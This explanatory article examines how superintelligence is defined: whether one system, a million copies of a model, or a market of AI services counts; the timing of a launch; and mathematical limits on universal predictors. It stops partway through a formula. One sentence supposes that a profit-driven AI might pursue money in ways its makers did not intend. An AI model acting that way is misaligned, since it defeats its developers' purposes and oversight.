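# Could one AI system do every task alone? How superintelligence is defined and what depends on it

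## What is superintelligence, and what is the dispute about?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human performance across nearly all domains. No such AI exists as of December 2026. People often picture it as a single machine that is better than humans at everything and needs no help. Some writers would instead apply the term to a large collection of AI systems that together outdo the best human organisations, even if no single system could do so alone. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects what a forecast of superintelligence predicts and what a law to restrain it would cover.

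### Models, instances and agents

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI model as a computer program, often created automatically by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. What the model has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A model is "open-weight" if its developer posts the weights for the public to download.

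An instance is one running copy of a model. A developer can train a model once and then run it as millions of instances, each doing a different job, which has no equivalent in human work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, points out that a digital copy can include memory as well as code. If one instance had spent a month learning a trade, its operator could copy it, and every copy would start with what the original had learned.

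A model on its own only turns an input into an output. For longer tasks, developers connect it to tools such as a memory, a web browser or the controls of a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these tools and the code that joins them to the model "scaffolding". The result is an agent, an AI system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal.

The Singapore glossary defines an AI system as "one or more" models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. By this definition, a product that uses five models behind one user interface is one system. Requiring superintelligence to be a single system therefore does not require it to be a single model, let alone a single instance.

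Artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually discussed as the milestone before superintelligence, is an AI system roughly as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues use the median human as the standard, while *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a human can. A machine that exactly matches the median person at every task will probably never exist, because AI's strengths and weaknesses are very different from people's. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on the subject, AI will probably be vastly superhuman at some important tasks before it reaches human level at all of them.

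The AI of late 2026 is already lopsided in this way. Jack Clark reports in a newsletter that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model completed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of its run. The conjecture, open since 2008, concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Genewein and colleagues list that proof among the year's results, along with the AI-run translation of a 500,000-line software project in under two weeks, but they still judge current models not general enough to count as AGI.

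### What a definition has to settle

Anyone who defines superintelligence has to decide which tasks count, whom the AI must beat, and what help it may have. Many definitions state only the first two explicitly.

Definitions of superintelligence usually count only cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write of AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The word "cognitive" excludes the manual parts of jobs such as plumbing and nursing, and "nearly" allows a few failures without specifying which. Superintelligence must also be broad. AlphaGo beat the best players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, but Genewein and colleagues exclude both because neither can do anything else.

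A definition can compare the AI with a typical person, the best expert in each field, a large organisation or the whole of humanity. These standards differ greatly. The best aircraft engineer cannot build an airliner alone, so an AI could outperform every individual engineer and still do worse than a manufacturer. People also perform better with better instruments and textbooks, and better still with help from AI. In the extreme case, as Genewein and colleagues observe, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. A comparison therefore needs a rule about what the humans may use.

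The plainest reading of "unaided" is without help from people. Tools seem less of a problem, since human chemists need laboratories too, and it would be odd to allow equipment to people but not to the AI. Help from other AI systems is harder to classify. If an instance passes half its work to a second copy of itself, Genewein and colleagues would not count that against it, because on their account a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. If it instead passes the work to a different model, which another company trained and runs, most people would hesitate to call the pair one system, even though the division of labour is the same and the finished work may be too.

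### One drug, three kinds of AI

Developing a new drug, from idea to approval, illustrates the choices. Somebody has to pick a target in the body, design a molecule that acts on it, test the molecule for toxicity in cells and animals, find a way to manufacture it, run trials on human volunteers and submit the results to a regulator. Drug companies spread this work over many specialists and many years. Three imagined kinds of AI might do it instead.

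Case A is a single model that outperforms every expert. It covers the whole project in one plan, and because it is better at toxicology than the toxicologists, it can reject a molecule at the design stage that would have failed in a trial years later.

Case B is a million coordinated copies of a model that is only as good as an expert. Their strength comes from their number and how well they communicate. Thousands of copies can each work on a candidate molecule while thousands more look for mistakes. Because the copies are alike, they can share what one of them learns far faster than human colleagues could.

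Case C is a market of specialised AI services run by different firms. One service finds targets, another designs molecules, and others plan trials or draft paperwork for the regulator. No service could do another's job. Contracts link the services, and a coordinator, either human or software, buys each one's output and passes it on.

All three might finish, and a regulator reading the final file might have no way to tell which kind of AI had produced it. Whether they all deserve the name "superintelligence" depends on the test:

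| Test, supposing that the drug reaches approval faster and more cheaply than a large company could manage | Case A: one model that outdoes every expert | Case B: a million expert-level copies | Case C: a market of specialised services |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole beats a large organisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One model does all the AI's work | Yes | Yes | No |
| A single instance beats the best expert in every field | Yes | No | No |

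Whether case B is closer to case A or case C depends on whether the reader counts the million copies as one system or as a workforce. The word "alone" is a problem even in case A, because volunteers have to take the drug in a trial and officials have to sign the approval, however capable the model is.

A million copies is a modest number given the current growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply the yearly gains from better hardware (1.5 times), rising investment (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times), which gives 11.25, and round down. Ten years at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion. In principle, that is enough to run ten billion instances for every one that can run today, which is more than the number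 of people alive. Each factor is uncertain, and they warn that more advanced models might need much more computing power per copy, which would reduce the number of copies.

### Risks of a state and risks of a step

Much of the worry about superintelligence concerns the transition to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord prefers to call step risks "transition risks", a term Bostrom's later work also uses.

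A state risk comes from remaining in some condition, and it grows with time. Asteroids are the standard example. If the chance of a fatal impact is *h* in any year, the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>. A transition risk comes from moving into a new condition. Humanity faces it once, when it makes the move, and moving more slowly does not generally increase it. Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord about the book, concluded that we should deal with state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks as sustainably as possible. The reference page *State vs. step risk* is more cautious, probably rightly. It says that state risks are a reason for speed, but that transition risks create no general presumption for or against delay, because everything depends on what the delay would change.

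Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient runs a small risk of dying each day, and this risk accumulates. Surgery carries a much larger risk all at once, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthier years. The patient could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but would still face the daily risk in the meantime.

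A small model makes the trade-off exact. Let *h* be the yearly background risk of extinction and *p*(*t*) the chance that superintelligence proves fatal if people launch it in year *t*. The chance of coming through both is then

e<sup>−*ht*</sup> × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

Waiting lowers the first factor and, if safety research is making progress, raises the second. The best time to launch is when these effects cancel, which happens when the chance of a safe launch is growing at a relative rate of *h* a year. Bostrom credits this result to a 2021 model by Binder. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year and research removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk, *p*, each year. Another year of waiting then lowers the launch risk by 0.1 × *p* but adds about 0.001 of background risk, so waiting is worthwhile until *p* has fallen to roughly 1%.

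The answer depends on inputs that are mostly guesses. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from a 50% chance that a superintelligence built that year would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something comparably final. It then supposes that each year of alignment research, which aims to give AI the goals its makers intend, lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001% a year on Ord's figures. If they were the only other danger, a year's delay would remove ten thousand times as much risk as it added. The paper describes its AI numbers as very uncertain. It also argues that other new technologies, such as engineered organisms, give a stronger reason for haste, because an obedient superintelligence might help contain their dangers.

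All of this assumes that superintelligence arrives on a particular date. Case A comes closest to this, because the model first runs on a particular day. In case C, the services appear one at a time over years, with no identifiable launch. Bostrom concedes that there may be no specific moment of launch, but expects the reasoning to carry over to a gradual process. It may, but a transition that lasts for decades starts to resemble a state, in which the danger accumulates each year. A transition can also create a danger that outlasts it, as the invention of nuclear weapons did, leaving a risk that has risen and fallen with world politics ever since. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumes that superintelligence would be different, because an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to remove all remaining risks. That assumption is more plausible for one commanding system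 than for a market in which no firm controls the whole.

### Why the choice of definition matters

Forecasts depend on how the milestone is defined. In a 2014 survey that the same paper describes, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The question about superintelligence set a stricter standard, a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions", and the median answer was a 10% chance within two years of the earlier milestone and 75% within thirty. The stricter standard could therefore move the date by decades, though a newspaper might report either date as "when AI overtakes us". Ord told Fitch of another survey, from 2016, in which more than three hundred machine-learning researchers were asked about AI that could do *every* task better and more cheaply than human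 workers. Their average estimate was a 50% chance by 2061. The two surveys differed in their respondents as well as their questions, so the gap between 2040 and 2061 can't be attributed entirely to the wording.

Some arguments don't need a precise definition of superintelligence. Bostrom declines to give one in the 2026 paper because, he argues, the trade-off between launching and waiting does not depend on where the line falls. Definitions matter more in law. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, describes the risk of "governance misspecification", in which a legislature uses a technical term as a proxy for its actual concern and the term later stops matching that concern. In the 1990s, for example, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with the threshold set at 195 million theoretical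 operations a second. Ordinary computers soon passed it. Officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, and the controls became increasingly ineffective at keeping computing power from the country's adversaries.

A threshold for superintelligence could also fail by describing the wrong kind of object. Courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts had in mind. A statute that took effect once "a single AI system" outperformed every human expert would cover case A. It might cover case B, after a long argument about the word "system". It would not apply to case C, even if the market of services did everything the legislators feared.

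## How do the main definitions differ?

Most definitions of superintelligence still resemble one that the British statistician I. J. Good published in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must therefore far outperform the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Good didn't mention help in the definition, but his design allowed plenty of it. He assumed a huge artificial neural network would work closely with an ordinary computer, and he saw no reason to deny it an information-retrieval installation costing millions of dollars, which would add little to the total price.

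Good's definition covers "all" intellectual activities, but his argument uses only one of them, designing machines. He argued that because this is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. A machine that surpassed everybody at designing machines could set off the explosion even if it were hopeless at poetry.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already considered whether there had to be a single machine. He expected machines to communicate so well that they could act as one, an advantage over human committees, which rely on slow speech. If the machines were linked closely enough, whether they were one or several would become "a matter of definition". He imagined the first two machines, one American and one Russian, meeting at a summit conference and deciding to connect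 themselves.

### Bostrom's intellects, single and collective

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, kept the comparison with the best individuals. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. "Practically" allows a few exceptions. The hardware can be anything, including a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. But Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than one human brain in many fields; for example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

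The second reason would not exclude case B, the million copies of an expert-level model, because anyone who asked them a question would get an immediate answer from one of the copies. Only the first reason could exclude it, and Bostrom gives no test for when a network of computers is an intellect and when it is more like a company.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book allowed a group to count as a superintelligence. It described three forms, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and its owner can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. Each form is best at different tasks, but any of them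 could eventually create the others, so all three can reach the same results.

The collective form has a different standard. According to *collective superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum that follows the book, the group's performance across many very general domains must vastly exceed "that of any current cognitive system". The comparison therefore covers both the individuals and the organisations that exist now. Today's firms don't meet this standard. A short explainer on the forum LessWrong, *are corporations superintelligent*, grants that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone, because people can split that job into human-sized pieces. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, or play great chess at one second a move.

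*Superintelligence 5* argues that speed is generally more useful than numbers. A person who thought ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. It allows an exception, since a group can combine different kinds of knowledge and approaches. A million copies of the same model would presumably have less of that variety than a million people.

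### Levels and scores

Neither Good nor Bostrom offered a way to check whether a particular machine qualifies. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) came closer by grading an AI's performance separately from its generality. Level 1 is roughly the standard of an unskilled person. Levels 2 to 4 begin at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a Level 5 system outperforms 100% of humans. An AI can reach any level narrowly or generally. AlphaFold is at Level 5 for one task. A system at Level 5 across a wide range of non-physical tasks counts as a superintelligence.

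The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question, so a model's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. Level 5 is easier to meet than Good's standard in one respect, because the system must outperform everyone but not by a wide margin. Morris and colleagues choose not to specify what share of tasks a general system must pass. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people are also bad at some things and still count as generally intelligent.

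Morris and colleagues treat the help humans get, the help the AI gets, and the AI's autonomy as separate issues. They leave open whether the humans in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools, and think the answer may depend on the task. For example, it makes more sense to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none. They count knowing when to ask a person for help as one of the skills that generality requires, so a system could sometimes ask for advice and still qualify as general. They rate how much the AI does by itself on another scale, with six levels of autonomy that run from no AI, through AI as a tool or consultant, to a fully autonomous agent. More capable AI makes the higher levels possible, but designers may choose a lower one. A general system with Level 5 performance would still be a superintelligence if its owners only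 let it answer questions.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of families of AGI definitions, rates the framework highly for being explicit about autonomy. It gives only partial credit for guarding against shifting goalposts, because there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks, and both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. Morris and colleagues did not supply a benchmark, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match and a way to evaluate AI systems on them.

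*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper's test divides cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each, including reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory storage. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

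Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter about tools than Good was. If a model has to search a database because it cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, they call the search a "capability contortion", a strength that masks a weakness. They say the same of a model that holds an entire project in working memory because it cannot form lasting memories. By that reasoning, Good's information-retrieval installation might have hidden a defect in his machine.

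The scoring also shows a problem with words such as "nearly" and "virtually", because which tasks a system fails may matter more than how many. An AI could score 90% overall with a zero on long-term memory storage, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it would be functionally impaired by a form of amnesia.

They define superintelligence separately, following Bostrom's 2014 book, as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. They also distinguish it from "recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research and development without human input, and "replacement AI", which performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and cheaply than people, so that human labour becomes economically obsolete. Of the three definitions, only the one for recursive AI requires working without human help, and it covers only AI research and development,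 the field on which Good's argument about an intelligence explosion depends.

Definitions of superintelligence can be inconsistent about which tasks count, even within one paper. In one part of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang limit superintelligence to cognitive tasks, but in the appendix they describe it as "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". Read literally, the second version might exclude a brilliant system without a body. In the same appendix, they object to the term AGI because a dangerous system might fail to qualify just because it can't fold clothes or drive a car.

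### Company definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is a high bar for AGI, and Morris and colleagues match it to their Level 4, one step below superintelligence. The definition includes autonomy, which Morris and colleagues put on a separate scale. It also uses the plural "systems" and doesn't require any one system to do all the work.

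Morris and colleagues criticise the charter's reliance on economic value. Some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined price. An AI also has to be in use to produce economic value, so a system that could do the work might fail to qualify because the law forbade its use.

OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered an even more commercial standard that defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who joined Microsoft in 2024, had earlier proposed the term "artificial capable intelligence". His test gives an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues like the emphasis on a long, complex, real-world task, but point out that an AI aimed only at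 profit might pursue it in ways its makers did not intend.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, instead sorts AI into safety levels by its dangerous capabilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends watching for specific capabilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Such lists can apply to specialised models as easily as to general ones, so people can use them without deciding what counts as superintelligence.

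### An AI that beats a research field

Genewein and colleagues moved the comparison from individuals to organisations. They define ASI as a system that exceeds the performance of large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. One ASI can consist of millions of instances, so it is hard to say whether it should be compared with one person or a crowd. They set the bar above both partly to make this question less pressing.

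By their rough numbers, the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, a group about the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts have ten years to work on a single problem, using the technology and cultural resources, such as textbooks, that were available in 2010. The AI must also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, so against 30,000 experts it would have to match or beat 300,000 person-years of work in about a year. Where adding people does not help, the humans may rely on their best individual, so in chess the AI would still have to beat the strongest player.

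Genewein and colleagues limit their imagined experts to the technology of 2010, which they judge insufficient for building a superintelligence to do the task for them. The fixed date also keeps the standard from rising as human tools improve.

They also considered a test they call "human obsolescence", which would count a system as superintelligent if it performed virtually the same alone as it did together with a large group of people. Some forecasting surveys use the phrase "unaided machines", but this test is stricter about "alone" than any other definition here because it depends on whether human help still adds something. Good expected people and machines in close partnership to do the best intellectual work until an ultraintelligent machine existed. The obsolescence test would put the start of superintelligence at the point where that partnership does virtually no better than the machine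 alone.

Genewein and colleagues set the obsolescence test aside for two reasons. The first is that it is harder to pass, possibly much harder, because people might use AI to extend their own abilities and so remain useful long after the AI had outperformed every organisation. A system that did ten years of a field's research in one year, but made a few important errors that human specialists could still catch, would pass the expert-collective test and fail the obsolescence test. The second is that the idea of obsolescence can mislead, because even if people could add no cognitive work, somebody would still have to use the system to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile. This reason seems weaker, since it is mainly an objection to the name.

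Their scheme also allows for a weaker kind of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. A system that was only as good as human experts, but across a broad set of tasks, would arguably qualify, because no person is an expert in everything. On this view, a single copy from case B might already be superintelligent in a weak sense, even without the other 999,999 copies.

### Doing a task and learning to do it

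Eric Drexler is known for the model of comprehensive AI services, in which many task-focused systems together provide superintelligent capability. In 2019 he complained that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence. A person can have one without the other, like a gifted child who learns quickly but can do little, or an experienced surgeon who can do a great deal but may be slow to learn anything new. The same is true of AI systems. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new memories.

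*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) sorts existing definitions along two axes. The first is whether the AI can do tasks or can learn to do them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. The paper, whose authors include Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, proposes replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and can also adapt to useful tasks they cannot do.

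Goldfeder and colleagues prefer learning partly because it is easier to measure. To verify that an AI can do everything, an examiner would need a list of tasks that keeps growing forever. Learning has a more natural measure, the speed at which an AI acquires new skills.

This measure is hard to apply because a system may learn some skills quickly and others slowly. An AI that mastered any board game in an hour might take years to learn how to run a clinic, so an examiner would still have to choose which skills to test. Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks beyond human ability only if they have "utility", but they leave open how to define it. They also fault Morris and colleagues for stressing performance over adaptation, which is a little unfair because Morris and colleagues explicitly require a general system to be able to learn new skills.

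If the ability to learn skills is enough, a superintelligent system need not have every skill at once. To develop a drug, for example, it could train a specialist in toxicology first and one in clinical trials later. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that any single system will adapt as humans do. They favour a variety of models and specialised modules, and do not want the same AI to predict protein structures and fold laundry. Their definition of superhuman adaptable intelligence therefore leaves open whether it would be one learner or a family of systems.

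The gap between learning a task and doing it is smaller for software than for people, because an operator can copy what one instance has learned to all the others. The first instance still needs time to learn, which could matter a great deal in an epidemic caused by an unfamiliar virus. It may also need people to supply data or correct its early attempts, even if it could do the task without human help afterward.

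### Six definitions and three cases

The table applies six definitions to the three imagined kinds of AI, assuming each does as well in other fields as it did in developing the drug.

| Definition | Case A: one model that outdoes every expert | Case B: a million expert-level copies | Case C: a market of specialised services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | Yes | If the copies count as one machine | No |
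| Bostrom in 1998, superintelligence | Yes | If the copies form one intellect | No |
| Bostrom in 2014, collective superintelligence | No, it is a quality superintelligence | Yes | Probably |
| Morris and colleagues, general Level 5 | Yes | A single copy, no; all together, perhaps | No |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Probably | Probably | Unclear |
| Goldfeder and colleagues, superhuman adaptable intelligence | If it can learn new tasks | If the copies can learn to surpass experts | Perhaps |

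Case A is a form of quality superintelligence rather than collective superintelligence, because it does not need many smaller intellects. Genewein and colleagues require a system to outdo large groups of experts as well as each expert individually. They count all of a model's instances as one system, so case A would probably qualify if its owner ran enough of them. Goldfeder and colleagues would reject case A if its abilities were fixed at the end of training, however strong those abilities were.

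The verdicts on case B depend on whether one copy or all million together are assessed. One copy is only as good as an expert, so it would reach Level 3 or 4 on Morris and colleagues' scale. The million together might outperform every human, but the framework has no rule for deciding whether they make up one system. Good would probably have accepted the million copies if they communicated closely. Bostrom's 1998 definition could include or exclude them, because it allows networks but excludes organisations.

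The arithmetic favours case B under the definition by Genewein and colleagues. If each copy worked at the speed of a human expert, a million copies would do 300,000 person-years of work in less than four months. They could waste 70% of their effort and still finish within a year. This holds only for work that can be divided among many copies. Extra copies cannot shorten an experiment that takes two years to run, and a million experts may not find an idea that is beyond any one of them.

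The definitions disagree most about case C. Its services belong to different firms and deal with one another through contracts, so they communicate much less tightly than Good had in mind and resemble the companies that Bostrom excluded in 1998. Individual services might reach Level 5 in their own specialities, as AlphaFold did, without making the market a general system. The 2014 collective definition fits better, if a narrow service counts as a "smaller intellect". Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of AI agents as one route to ASI, but they also require an ASI to be an artificial general intelligence, and no single service in case C is general. For Goldfeder and colleagues, the answer would depend largely on how quickly firms could train a new service when a new task appeared. OpenAI's charter, which uses the plural "systems", would cover the market most easily, as long as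 the services needed little supervision.

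## Can any system perform every task?

Most definitions of superintelligence qualify the word "all" with "nearly" or "virtually", and there is a good mathematical reason to do so. If the tasks include every problem somebody could write down, no computer program can do them all, however large it is or however long it runs. The simplest proof concerns a program that only has to guess the next digit in a list of 0s and 1s.

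### A sequence that defeats its predictor

A sequence of digits is computable if some program can print it digit by digit, forever. A computable predictor is a program that reads the digits so far and always returns a guess at the next one. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no universal learning machine is possible, criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to reduce reasoning from evidence to formal rules.

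Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gives a short version of the argument. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, allows the predictor unlimited time, memory and data. It may also make mistakes, as long as they stop at some point. The following construction still defeats any computable predictor *p*:

1. Run *p* before any digits have appeared, and make the first digit the opposite of its guess.
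2. Show *p* that digit, and make the second digit the opposite of its next guess.
3. Carry on in the same way for ever, always showing *p* the whole sequence so far.

A program can print this sequence by running *p* and reversing each guess, so the sequence is computable, yet *p* gets every digit wrong. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument.

Suppose *p* guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. The first five digits are then:

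| Digits so far | Guess by *p* | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The result, 10101, alternates. A rule that starts with 0 and then always guesses the opposite of the last digit would get only the first digit wrong. But the same construction, applied to that rule, produces 11111, which the majority rule predicts correctly after one mistake. Each rule gets every digit wrong on a sequence where the other makes only one mistake. A program that combined the two rules could learn both sequences, but the construction would then produce a new sequence on which that program gets every digit wrong.

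Guessing at random helps the predictor little. Legg shows that the construction can estimate which digit the predictor is less likely to guess and use that digit, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

Legg also shows how complex a predictor has to be. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A trillion zeros have a low complexity because a one-line program can print them. The sequence that defeats *p* is at most slightly more complex than *p*, since a program can produce it by running *p* and reversing each guess. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits must therefore have a complexity of at least roughly *n* bits. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would be among those it was supposed to learn.

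So no short program can predict everything. The requirement applies only to a predictor that must learn every sequence up to some complexity, and a simple rule can still learn some very complex ones. For example, a rule that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that begins with a billion random digits and continues with zeros for ever.

Case A, the single model that outdoes every expert, is a program, so it fails on some computable sequence. The same is true of the million copies in case B. If software does all the work in case C, the services and the contracts between them also amount to one large program, so the argument applies to the whole market. The diagonal argument is therefore no reason to expect many systems to succeed where one would fail. It also applies to people if a computer could in principle simulate a brain.

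The tasks that it rules out are also peculiar, because setting one requires a copy of the predictor and enough computing power to run that copy at every step. This could happen in a contest such as rock-paper-scissors, where anyone playing against an open-weight model could download a copy and use it to work out the model's next move, unless the model chose its moves at random. But a model that lost every such game could still design drugs better than any company.

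### Averaging over every possible task

The No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, make a broader claim about learning from examples. A learning algorithm sees the correct labels for some inputs and has to guess the labels of the others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a simple version for a finite set of inputs, each with one of two labels. If the training examples leave at least one input unseen, then

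E<sub>*f*~*U*</sub>[*L*(*A*(*S*))] = 1/2.

Here *A* is the learning algorithm, *S* is the set of training examples, *f* is the true labelling, and *L* is the share of unseen inputs that *A* labels wrongly. The average E<sub>*f*~*U*</sub> gives every possible labelling the same weight. On this average, every learning algorithm labels exactly half of the unseen inputs wrongly.

An example with three inputs shows why. Each input can have one of two labels, so there are eight ways to label all three. The table compares two opposite rules for guessing the third label from the first two.

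| True labels of the three inputs | Labels the learner sees | Rule: repeat the second label | Rule: reverse the second label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | right | wrong |

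Both rules are right in four of the eight cases, and so is any other rule. Whatever two labels the learner sees, two labellings remain possible, and they differ only in the third label, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald work out a similar result for predicting a sequence. In their example, someone guesses each morning, for three days, whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Every rule is right on all three days in exactly one history and wrong on all three in exactly one other, which is the history the diagonal construction would produce. Each rule makes one mistake in three of the remaining histories and two mistakes in the other three.

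Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, although he did not claim that they perform equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject even the average claim, because it depends on giving every labelling the same weight. Under that weighting, the labels already seen carry no information about the next one, so the theorem assumes that learning is impossible. Wolpert thought that anyone who preferred one algorithm had to justify a different weighting, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he failed to justify the equal weighting his own claim required.

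They accept a weaker statement that doesn't depend on an average. For any algorithm that learns from data alone, there is a situation where it does badly and another algorithm does well. Every such learner therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favor some patterns over others.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who want to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, use No Free Lunch to argue that a truly general AI is infeasible. They also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among more and more tasks, the amount for each approaches zero, and a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better.

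Goldfeder and colleagues are right to object to a definition that covers everything computable, although the diagonal argument makes the point more directly. They also call the framework by Morris and colleagues infeasible, but the theorem gives little support for that claim. The framework requires only a wide range of tasks, whereas the theorem covers every possible labelling with equal weight. A general system also doesn't have to be the best possible learner for each task to outperform every human. The energy argument assumes that tasks have little in common. If tasks overlap, the energy needed does not grow in proportion to their number. Learning to read, for example, helps with both law and medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help if the tasks share structure, but warn that it can do harm if they conflict.

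How much real tasks have in common is partly an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real tasks have a great deal in common, because real data are far simpler than random data. At most about one in 512 binary strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. Real datasets usually compress by much more than ten bits.

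In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues arranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays as if the numbers were pixels in a picture, then trained neural networks designed for images on them. The networks learned from the tables even though the data had no spatial structure. The researchers accounted for most of this success mathematically by showing that the networks had found simple solutions. In another experiment, the 2020 language model GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences that short formulas could generate. Untrained language models with random weights had a similar bias.

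These results undermine the claim that every subject needs its own specially designed learner. They don't show that one learner will match the best specialist. A preference for simplicity also doesn't guarantee success, even on simple data. For example, a short program can encrypt a message with a short key, but if the cipher is a good modern one, no known learner can recover the message without the key.

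### The best possible agent on average

If equal weights are a poor way to average over tasks, simpler tasks could count for more. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, built a measure of intelligence on this idea:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
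- μ is an environment, such as a game or a simulated world, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
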